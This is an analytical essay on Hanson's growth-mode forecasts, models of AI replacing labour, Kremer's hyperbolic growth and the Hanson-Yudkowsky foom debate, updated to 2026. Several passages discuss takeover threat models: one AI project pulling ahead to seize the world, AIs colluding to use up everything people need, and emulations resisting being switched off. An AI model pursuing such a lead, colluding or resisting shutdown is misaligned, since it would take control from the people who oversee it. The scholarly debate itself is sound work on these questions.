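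Finney read an earlier version in March 2000 and was puzzled by the date of 2020. He asked whether farming could still be larger than industry. He also doubted that industry could double every 6.3 years, since the American stock market had taken fifteen to twenty years to double for most of the century. Hanson answered that the economy was still in the middle of the transition, where it grows at only half the final rate. In May, Hanson conceded that much of the economy outside farming would have to count as part of the "old" mode, and suggested that the new mode might be science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double.

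The doubling time of world product has not moved towards 6.3 years since then. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. By Hanson's account, the doubling time should have fallen to about thirteen years by 2019.

### From the past modes to the next one

Hanson's extrapolation is short:

1. The economy has switched to a much faster mode before, so it may do so again.
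2. The next speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones, which were about 150, 250 and 140 times.
3. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.
4. The industrial mode will last for about as many doublings as an earlier mode did, which gives a date for the switch.

As an illustration, Hanson assumed that the new mode first raised the growth rate noticeably in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Six years is long enough to count as a soft takeoff, but by the end the economy would be doubling every few weeks.

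He called step 3 a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision comes from three numbers that happen to be close together, and one of them compares an economy with the size of animal brains. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, using all three numbers gives a 95 percent range for the next doubling time of about half a week to seven weeks. Using only the two transitions between economies widens the range to between about an hour and a half and seven years, so the data don't even show that growth will speed up.

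The early numbers were also unstable. The version Finney read had two modes before farming, with doubling times of 1.37 million years and 130,000 years. The speed-up between them was only about tenfold, and a similar speed-up today would give a doubling time of seven months. When Hanson later replaced the prehistoric population figures, the two modes merged into one. His other model, the sum of four curves, gave doubling times from about three weeks to four years.

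The dates in step 4 vary even more. Counting all the growth that each mode caused puts the next switch in 1976 or 1996, or in 2072 if the estimate is based on the brain mode. Counting only the doublings that occurred while a mode was dominant gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In another 1998 paper, Hanson quoted a median date of around 2025 for a switch to a doubling time of one to two years, though the world economy grew by about 3 percent that year.

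Hanson tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. World product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The four-curve model predicted 35-fold, and the one he preferred predicted 22-fold because it put the transition to industry forty years too late. He concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than dates. But the industrial mode was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the models can extend a mode that has already started, not that they can predict a new one.

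Hanson called the result "a fantastic and radical prediction". He defended it by pointing out that a similar forecast would have seemed just as fantastic before farming or before industry. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the prediction only because it is strange, but many forecasts that seemed fantastic turned out to be wrong.

The extrapolation is an example of the outside view, in which a forecaster uses the record of similar past cases instead of analyzing how the present one works. The result depends on the reference class, the set of cases that count as similar. Hanson chose the changes between growth modes. A forecaster who chose the past two centuries in the richest countries would expect no speed-up, because output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. History doesn't show which class is right, so Hanson also needed a reason why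 growth might jump again.

### Workers that can be copied

Hanson offered such a reason in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Economists distinguish between machines that complement workers, making them more valuable as carriages did for horses, and machines that substitute for workers, taking over their work as cars did. Most machines in history had complemented human labour, and wages had risen. Hanson asked what would happen if computers could do a person's whole job.

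He started from a standard growth model, in which output depends on general technology, labour, computers and other capital such as factories. Steady growth is then

growth rate = (t + αn + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

Here t is the yearly improvement in general technology, n is the growth of the human workforce, and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. The Greek letters measure how strongly output depends on labour (α), other capital (β) and computers (γ). Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed t was 1 percent, n was 1.5 percent, and computer prices halved every two years, which makes c about 35 percent. The formula then gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, or a doubling every sixteen years, which is close to the economy's actual growth rate.

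Once computers can do every job, labour becomes another use for computers. Labour's 0.25 is added to γ, which rises to 0.27, and growth jumps to 45 percent a year. Falling computer prices now lower the cost of more than a quarter of what goes into production, instead of a fiftieth, which alone would raise growth to about 22 percent. Owners can also spend their profits on more computer workers, as they do on more factories, and this roughly doubles that rate. They cannot expand a human workforce this way, because children take two decades to grow up.

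Hanson tried several variations:

| Assumption | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|
| Computers only complement people | 16 years |
| Computers can do every job | 18 months |
| People keep some jobs (α falls to 0.05 instead of 0) | 27 months |
| α, β and γ are all 20 percent larger | Under 6 months |

In these calculations, technology improves at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows. Hanson considered this conservative and also tried a version in which production experience improves technology. There, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from sixteen years to thirteen months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated without limit. Because such small changes in α alter the result so much, this version is a poor guide to the actual rate. The simpler fixed-rate model is more useful because a reader can see which assumptions produce the fast growth.

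The switch can be gradual. In a more detailed model, each job has its own point at which a computer becomes cheaper than a person. With suitable numbers, computers go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years.

### Why he expected emulations first

Hanson's model applies to any machine that can replace a worker, but he thought the first such machines would probably be copies of human brains. In a 1994 essay in *Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine, he had argued for taking this possibility seriously. He later told Yudkowsky that writing an intelligent program seemed to require a huge number of small insights, which researchers were collecting slowly. Copying a brain would avoid this work, much as engineers can run an old program on a new computer by imitating the old computer accurately, even if nobody remembers how the program works.

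An emulation would also fit the model especially well because it would have the skills of the person it came from. A firm could copy one good engineer a thousand times without training any of the copies.

So far nobody has emulated a human brain, but programs that learn from huge amounts of text already do a good deal of paid work. Hanson was right that hand-written AI would progress slowly, but he underestimated machine learning. That mistake hardly affects the economic argument, because a firm can copy a trained program as easily as an emulation.

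### Who would get the output

In Hanson's model, wages first rise and then fall. As long as people do all the work that needs intelligence, the wage is a fixed share of output per person, so it rises with the economy. Once a computer can do the same work, nobody will pay a person more than the computer costs. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years, and may drop below what a person needs to live.

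Total output could grow quickly while wages fell. If growth continued at 45 percent for ten years, the economy would be about 90 times as large, but there would be about 2,900 times as many machine workers, each earning 1/32 of the old wage. Hanson compared this to the world of Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population grows until most people can barely survive.

People could still become rich as owners. If they kept a constant share of all capital, including the machines, their income would grow as fast as the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan, who discussed the matter with Hanson, summed up his view in *What the Future Holds* as being that humans will go on living well above subsistence, but intelligent machines will vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to keep running. This claim is about the average human, and a person who owns nothing and lives by working would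 be ruined. Hanson also allowed that human wages could rise again if customers wanted to be served by real people.

The forecast also assumes that people keep their property while machines do nearly all the work. A growth model cannot show whether they would, because it is built on that assumption.

### How good are the ancient numbers?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found most estimates of growth before modern times extremely unreliable. He traced one widely used set of population figures, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The economist Michael Kremer used these figures in 1993. Hanson's farming mode also depends on them, because De Long took his population estimates for the last twelve thousand years from the same book.

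Garfinkel was confident only that growth had sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and he thought this could have been a one-off event. If he is right, Hanson has only one well-documented transition, which is too few to estimate how much such transitions vary.

### Kremer's curve

In Kremer's model, growth speeds up continuously rather than passing through separate modes. More people have more ideas, everybody can use a good idea once somebody has had it, and better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas. The population's growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to its size.

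A more general version is

growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is the size of the population or economy and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is more than 0, the curve is roughly a hyperbola and reaches infinity after 1/(B × the present growth rate) years. With B at 1, as in Kremer's model, and growth at 1 percent a year, that takes a century. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960 and got Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth, however, has been slowing since the 1960s.

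Hanson fitted a hyperbola to his own data. It reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for his preferred model of three growth modes. But that model had eight adjustable numbers, while the hyperbola had only three, so we would expect the model to fit better. Paul Christiano made this objection to models with three exponential curves in his reply to Garfinkel. He added that they fit badly after 1500, when the records are best and growth clearly accelerated.

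Roodman improved the hyperbolic model by adding random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that follows. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, he estimated B at 0.55. The median date for infinite output in his model is 2047. Roodman knew that infinite output was impossible, but he thought the result might point towards either much faster growth, with AI as the most plausible cause, or a collapse. He also thought that the world economy is probably less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

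Roodman also noticed that Hanson's modes imply a similar outcome. If each mode is over a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for about the same number of doublings, the mode after the one with a two-week doubling time would begin within months, and infinitely many modes would fit into less than a year. Hanson had projected only one more mode because he thought growth would soon reach physical limits.

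The two models differ most about the near future. If growth follows Kremer's curve, it should already be speeding up. Under the growth-modes model, it may stay at its present rate for a long time and then jump, as AI Impacts points out in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*. The steady growth of recent decades fits the growth-modes model better, although it also fits Garfinkel's one-off event.

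Kremer's loop nevertheless supports Hanson's argument about machine labour. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson explained why growth stopped accelerating. For ten thousand years, extra output had led to extra people. In the late nineteenth century, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they became better off, and the loop broke. If machines can do people's work, extra output can again produce extra workers, and far more quickly than before. This is a better reason to expect faster growth than the spacing of three past transitions, because it identifies why the acceleration stopped and what would restart it.

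### What economists have added

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments on both sides. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world product is at least 30 percent above its previous peak, which Hanson's 45 percent would satisfy. It concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because no one has tested the models under conditions like these.

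The most serious objection is that the work machines cannot do could limit growth. In Hanson's model, growth is only a little slower if people keep some jobs, because the economy can make up for scarce human work by using more of everything else. If it cannot, those jobs become a bottleneck. For example, if every product needs ten equally long steps and machines do nine of them instantly, production is ten times as fast, but it gets no faster until somebody automates the last step. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. How much it matters depends on whether machines eventually do everything, as Hanson's fastest results assume, or leave a few essential tasks, including physical ones, to people.

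Other economists question whether steady growth is exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They found strong evidence across countries and periods that it rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it takes a hundred years to reach 200, and its growth rate falls from 1% to 0.5% over that time. This counts against Hanson's assumption that each mode has its own constant doubling time.

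The same research gives some support to Hanson's idea that growth changes in jumps. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the yearly gain itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These steps are much smaller than his hundredfold speed-ups, and all of them happened in economies where people did the research and most of the work.

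## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate: could one project pull ahead of the world?

Hanson expected many firms and machines to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one machine to leave everybody else behind. They argued about this on Overcoming Bias, posting on most days from 12 November to mid-December 2008. They had already exchanged a first round of posts in June and talked at a conference in Oxford. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller wrote guest posts, and much of the best argument was in the comments. MIRI later published the exchange as a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The blogger Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as a new reader, wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that it has an "iconic status" among transhumanists, like the Lincoln-Douglas debates.

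### What "foom" means

"Foom" imitates the sound of something bursting into flame. Yudkowsky used it for a fast, local increase in an AI's abilities. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. By "local" he meant that one machine or project, which he pictured as "a brain in a box in a basement", would pull ahead of the rest of the world combined. The resulting AI would be far more intelligent than anything else around, and could quickly develop technology that would take people decades.

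Hanson objected mainly to the idea that a takeoff would be local, with one project pulling ahead of the world, whereas most critics objected to its predicted speed. He thought the whole economy might one day double every few weeks, but if thousands of firms shared in that growth, nobody could take over.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson even accepted that if one AI could suddenly take over the world, and nobody could stop all the projects trying to build it, the only reasonable plan was to be first with an AI whose goals were known and carefully chosen. But he doubted the premise. He put the chance that a single hand-written AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful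 at less than 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

### A few big insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine they were investors reading the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that its engineers can use to improve one another, with tool A improving tool B, B improving C, and C improving A. It plans to keep its improvements secret and repeat this cycle until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

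The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer at the Stanford Research Institute. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at building tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team and a plan for improving its own tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and those usually come from a large community of builders and users.

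In February 2010 Hanson made the same point with cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people had organised the city. Anybody who discovered a deep theory of cities could build a better city on empty land and make trillions. Nobody worries about this, because a good city depends on getting a huge number of details right. Hanson thought minds were like cities, with so many parts depending on one another that nobody could successfully redesign the whole at once.

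Yudkowsky answered that some insights are worth far more than others. He defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Hanson agreed that large insights exist, but thought there were few of them and very many small ones.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the difference between chimpanzees and people. They share about 95 percent of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago, yet people build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees do not. A small change in brain design can evidently make an enormous difference to ability. Paul Christiano later found a weakness in this argument. Evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so a large and easy gain could go unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department,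 and whose sales leap when it finally does. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would probably find a weaker version of such an ability first.

The argument about insights became sharpest over Cyc, Lenat's huge collection of hand-entered facts. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had wasted his life on it. Hanson, who had also appealed to Lenat's judgement in 1998, pointed out that Yudkowsky considered Lenat's Eurisko the most sophisticated self-improving program ever built, so he should take seriously the lesson Lenat had drawn from it. Lenat thought programs learned slowly because they knew too little to read and learn for themselves. If he was right, a clever new architecture would not be enough to start a foom.

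Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained hardly any knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc would be left with statements connecting meaningless symbols to one another. Hanson answered that a person would fail this test too, because nobody could hold a conversation if every word they spoke or heard was replaced in this way. Yudkowsky then returned to the chimpanzee, saying that a trainer can teach one to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He added that Cyc's design was far cruder than a chimpanzee's brain. Hanson thought that nobody knew which weak ability was best to start from, and that it might still be answering encyclopedia questions.

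### Feedback

Even one great insight would give a project only a single jump. To get from there to a foom, Yudkowsky needed each improvement to lead to more. His argument used the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection is a slow example and human thought a much faster one. Yudkowsky arranged the causes of human achievement in five levels:

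1. Evolution, which wired the brain.
2. The brain's own algorithms, which people use without being able to see or rewrite them.
3. Methods for using the brain well, such as those of science.
4. Knowledge, such as how much weight steel can support.
5. Particular tasks, such as building a bridge.

A change near the top affects everything below it. People have made great progress on levels 3 to 5 with much the same brains as the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be changing level 2, and the improved version would then make the next change. Yudkowsky thought this had no precedent, so he considered past growth a poor guide to what would follow.

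He admitted that feedback often dies out. An optimising compiler, for example, makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. Suppose this makes it 20 percent faster, and it uses the time saved to look for further improvements. If each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, the second adds 4 percentage points, the third adds 0.8, and the total never passes 25 percent. Eurisko's self-improvement had dwindled in a similar way.

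Yudkowsky explained the difference between fizzling and exploding with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If k, the average number of further splits that each split causes, is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place, his team slowly pulled out the last control rod. The radiation rose and levelled off several times until k reached 1.0006. It then doubled every two minutes, whereas at a k of 0.9994 little would have happened. Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

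Yudkowsky concluded, as he had in 1998, that a self-improving AI would either stay flat or go foom, and that only a narrow range of conditions would allow a smooth, slow rise. In a nuclear pile, a tiny change can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows, but the speed of the growth also depends on how far k is above 1 and how long each round takes. An economy that invests its output in more production also has a k above 1, yet the world economy takes around twenty years to double. Yudkowsky himself noted that neutrons are interchangeable, whereas an AI cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and so has to keep inventing new ones.

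Hanson's main answer was that such loops already exist. Engineers use computers to design better computers, and programmers use programming languages to write better ones. Each important innovation adds to what people can deliberately improve. He asked why only a change to the architecture of a mind should count as "recursive".

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The mouse and the word processor helped people with typing and editing, but most of the work of invention takes place inside the brain, which Engelbart could not change. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have been different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. If Engelbart thought his tools affected ten times as much of the work as they did, an expected gain of 20 percent was really 2 percent. His team also depended on outsiders for nearly all of its progress. A group that produces 1 percent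 of the technology it uses and makes its own research 50 percent more productive will speed up its overall progress by only half a percent.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was not sure that this settled the matter. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), he supposed that writing takes up 2 percent of research and an AI's own thinking 90 percent. Better word processors soon run out of writing to speed up, and Häggström asked whether better thinking would reach a similar limit once experiments and deliveries became the bottleneck. Eliminating the writing time would make research about 2 percent faster, while eliminating the thinking time would make it ten times as fast. So Yudkowsky was right that the two loops differ greatly in size, but Häggström was also right that the larger one has a limit, unless the AI can also speed up the remaining 10 percent.

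Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's levels against history. If changes near the top matter most, he reasoned, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. The record did not fit this well, because the transitions to humans, farming and industry had all raised growth by similar factors even though they involved different levels. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming.

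Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into the theory. Yudkowsky was interested in how quickly good designs appear, and population or output can be a poor measure of that. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but needs 10 percent more food may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves in total. He also thought that changes to the upper levels were rare, so most of history had happened without them. This protected the theory from Hanson's test but left it with less support. Hanson asked why anybody should worry about a future change at the upper levels if past ones had no clear connection with faster growth.

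### Would the leader's secrets leak?

Hanson thought the size of the leader's advantage depended on ordinary facts about competition. He listed about fifteen factors, including these:

| Widens the gap between competitors | Narrows the gap |
|---|---|
| They start with very different resources. | They learn about one another's work. |
| Each win makes the next one easier. | They share standards, so they can use what they learn. |
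| Quality depends on a few crucial choices. | They buy supplies from one another. |
| The first to seize a resource can defend it cheaply. | They own shares in one another. |

Hanson thought that leaders' advantage over their rivals had shrunk over time. The first form of life left no trace of any rival. Early humans displaced other species, which could not acquire human genes. But farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads, because their neighbours could copy them. He explained the gap between people and chimpanzees the same way. A useful change in the human brain could spread only through human descendants, whereas a useful idea can spread to anyone who understands it.

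Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but expected AI to resemble the earlier cases. AI projects had very little in common, and he expected their minds to differ so much that an improvement to one would be of little use in another. People would benefit even less, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. If several AIs did learn to trade improvements, he wrote, they could take off together, reach a compromise among themselves and use up everything people need to live. This second argument is the more important one because, even if Hanson was right about leaks between machines and no single project won, people could still lose control to the machines as a group.

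The two men also disagreed about self-sufficiency. Yudkowsky argued that a project becomes more dangerous as it takes over its own supply chain. A software company relies on others for its chips and electricity, so it cannot improve them. A machine that could build anything from raw atoms, including its own parts and power supply, would depend on nobody. Hanson reposted part of his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which argued that futurists habitually imagine self-sufficient units, such as space colonies that make everything they need. He thought they did this because humans evolved in small, independent tribes. He wrote that isolated groups do become more capable over time, but groups that trade with the whole world become even more capable.

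### Shulman's emulations

Hanson tested the need for friendliness in a scenario he understood well, a race to emulate a human brain. He expected dozens of groups to join once a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner would be little more than a year ahead. Its first emulation would be very expensive, so it would look for ways to make emulations cheaper and start selling them as soon as one cost less than a human worker. The owners would become extremely rich, but rivals would soon catch up.

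Shulman, in a guest post of 22 November, asked why the leader would sell. His argument goes as follows:

1. The project's few thousand human engineers are still making good progress at the moment when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a real one.
2. From then on, the project can run emulations of its own best engineers. With a large part of a country's computers, it could run millions.
3. The emulated engineers find ways to run emulations more efficiently, so the same computers can hold more of them.

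He put the third step into symbols. Let s be the total number of researcher-years spent on the design, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The stock of research then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

where e depends on s. If e rises more slowly than s, each doubling of s takes longer than the last. If e rises faster than s, each takes less time. Shulman thought that steady growth required a very particular relationship between the two, and that ten times as much hardware would turn it into an explosion. This goes too far. If e is simply proportional to s, growth is steady for any amount of hardware, and ten times as much hardware makes each doubling ten times as short. But a project whose doubling time falls from ten months to one could still gain a decisive lead.

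Hanson replied that selling emulations at a profit would only make the leader rich, and that anyone else with money could invest in research too. Yudkowsky objected that the leader could use its own emulations as researchers, so it would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is the income someone gives up by using a thing instead of renting it out. If an emulation could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, using it for the leader's own research costs the leader $50 an hour, even if the computer costs only $1. Shulman answered that as long as only the leader knew how to make cheap emulations, it would get a far higher return on its research spending than anyone else. Shulman's argument is stronger here, because Hanson's assumes that competitors can already buy or rent emulations. But it doesn't answer Hanson's doubts about whether the secret would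 last long enough.

Shulman also saw a dilemma in Hanson's future economy, where emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware. Suppose millions of copies of a programmer called Alice know an old programming language, and investors then train copies of Bob in a new one. Nobody needs the Alices now, so the owners of their hardware switch them off. If the Alices resist, human owners may lose everything. If the owners can make the Alices accept being switched off, they could also make an army of loyal emulations, and a government could use such an army to take over the world. Hanson saw no need for extreme obedience. He suggested, for example, retiring old copies to a slow, cheap virtual world, or training several versions of each person so that no family of copies would disappear at once.

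By this stage Hanson was worried about the discussion itself. He wrote that anyone can describe a new technology as a war that one side must win, and that if enough people believe the description, it becomes true. Yudkowsky answered that this prophecy can fulfil itself only with technologies where secrecy lets one group win but sharing prevents it. He thought nanotechnology was probably like this. With some other technologies, nobody can pull far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. With AI, he expected sudden jumps so large that the leader would have the option of taking over, whatever everyone had agreed beforehand. Hanson replied that he was still waiting to hear an argument for that claim.

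### Which ideas to trust

Much of the disagreement was about method. Hanson said he used ideas from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them on many cases. Yudkowsky was using ideas he had worked out himself, which hardly anyone else had adopted or tested, so Hanson thought Yudkowsky should have to show why they were better.

Yudkowsky divided problems into three kinds. When someone can predict every part precisely, as with the path of a moon rocket, they can calculate a result nobody has seen before. When a problem is one of many similar cases, such as estimating how long a project will take, the outside view works best. When something is really new, the outside view fails too, and the best anyone can do is take what he called the weak inside view, which means studying the causes and drawing rough conclusions where the evidence is very one-sided. For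 example, human engineers produced Moore's law while thinking at human speed, so he was sure that engineers who thought a million times faster would make faster progress, though he couldn't say how much faster. He wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if reality turned out otherwise.

Hanson was less attached to his own forecast, and saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. He also thought that all reasoning uses comparisons, and that the useful question is which features matter for the purpose. A hammer's weight matters if we want to carry it, and its colour matters if we want to hang it on the wall. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in the same class came close to assuming the conclusion.

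The weak inside view is a reasonable method for the Moore's law example, where it supports only a rough conclusion. But Yudkowsky also used it to support quantitative claims, such as a takeoff of weeks rather than decades and a narrow range of conditions for a smooth takeoff. Hanson's method was weak too, because three or four transitions are too few to show what a new kind of machine will do. Häggström, who teaches statistics, agreed that this was too small a sample.

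Hanson and Yudkowsky did settle a point about economics. Yudkowsky had written that economists treat new discoveries as coming from a black box. Hanson and a reader pointed him to a large body of research on how an economy produces its own innovations, and he withdrew the remark and went to read the research.

### Later rounds

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Hanson reported that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He gave the shift little weight because he thought the side with the more unusual view generally gains votes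 in such debates. He wrote that the main question was now how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking were.

MIRI asked Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk, to summarise both debates for the 2013 book. Häggström called the 56-page result "competent and fair" but thought it added little. He did not know who was right. For most of the book he found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing, but he thought Hanson's objection about Engelbart was good. He had reservations about both men. Yudkowsky had written a dialogue in which a sceptic who has never seen an intelligent creature mocks the idea that human brains could outdo evolution. Häggström enjoyed it, but it reminded him of cranks who point out that people laughed at Galileo too.

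Hanson restated his view in July 2014 in a post called *I Still Don't Get Foom*, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He compared intelligence to industry, which needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Somebody in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make everyone in town bow down. Hanson thought that intelligence, too, was only a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good parts, so no single project could find one place to improve it all at once.

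### Insights and scale since 2008

Both men were wrong about how AI would arrive. Hanson expected brain emulations first, but Alexander observes that machine learning has progressed a lot faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky expected success to come from deep mathematical insights into intelligence. Instead, companies trained increasingly large general-purpose neural networks on enormous amounts of data.

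Language models count against Hanson's claim that intelligence consists of many separate parts. The same kind of network, trained mostly by predicting text, learned to translate, write programs and prove theorems, without a separate set of inventions for each ability. Yudkowsky had already cited AlphaGo Zero as support for his view. In 2017 this DeepMind program taught itself to play Go better than any person, using a fairly simple design and no human games. Hanson's reply, that one narrow game showed little about general intelligence, was fair at the time but is much harder to apply to a language model.

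Yudkowsky did not foresee this either. In September 2021 he wrote, in a comment to the investor Jaan Tallinn, that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality could be more extreme than his forecasts, not as a concession to Hanson. It is still an important correction, because progress through scale requires huge computers, a worldwide supply of chips and thousands of engineers, none of which a brain in a basement had.

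In the argument over Cyc, Yudkowsky was right about Lenat's method, since nobody built human-level AI by typing in facts. But Lenat and Hanson were right that a program needs to know a great deal, and that question-answering was a promising place to begin. Yudkowsky's test with meaningless symbols turned out to be a poor one, because a language model receives each piece of text as an arbitrary number and learns to use these numbers from how people combine the pieces of text.

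### Feedback, leaks and leads in 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so part of Yudkowsky's loop has closed. This weakens Hanson's comparison with ordinary tools, because these systems do some of the thinking that a word processor leaves to its user. But AI has also spent years in the middle ground that Yudkowsky thought was so narrow, where it helps to improve AI without taking over the work. Christiano had predicted this, arguing that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it. People still do part of the research, so nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does all of it.

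Hanson's prediction that advances would leak between projects has held up best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar ability, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. Researchers change employers and read one another's papers. Nearly all the labs use versions of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, so the AI systems that Yudkowsky expected to be incompatible have similar designs. Developers can also train a new model on the answers of a stronger one. But as Yudkowsky said, none of this lets people install these improvements in their own brains.

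The leaks provide less protection the faster AI improves. A three-month lead is small if AI takes years to go from human level to far beyond it, but decisive if that takes three weeks. In 2008 Hanson said he found it hardest to believe that a takeoff would be shorter than the time rivals need to react. Laboratories already use new models in their own research before releasing them, as Shulman expected an emulation project to do, which gives a leader some time when nobody can copy its best work.

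Hanson has not changed his mind. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he put the chance of a foom that ends in disaster at much less than 1 percent, because it requires too many unlikely things at once. An AI would have to find a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method and that keeps working across a wide range of tasks and through enormous gains. It would also have to become an agent with its own aims, instead of a tool, and those aims would have to change radically as it grew. Developers have since deliberately turned their models into agents because customers want them, so that assumption is no longer unlikely. The dispute still centres on the assumption about self-improvement. Hanson's case against it rests, as it did in 2008, on the record of earlier technologies, none of which could do research.

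## Arguments and equations for an intelligence explosion

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly in words about whether an AI's improvements would compound. Others tried to make the claim precise with equations or a formal argument. Their conclusions depend largely on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which nobody had measured.

### One equation, three outcomes

The simplest model of the feedback loop is

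dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes the returns. Doubling A doubles the speed of progress if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1. This is the equation behind Kremer's curve with capability in place of population, and r equals B + 1.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so that capability first grows at 10 percent a year:

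| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

When r is 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second 11.7, so growth continues but keeps slowing in percentage terms. When r is 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. When r is 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years and the second 4.1, and doubling times keep shrinking so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity, meaning only that a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

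In these terms, Hanson thought r was probably not much above 1, because the problems get harder as the AI improves, and Yudkowsky thought it was well above 1. Early data would hardly have helped them settle the disagreement, because after five years the highest and lowest columns differ by only 14 percent, less than the error in most measurements of AI progress.

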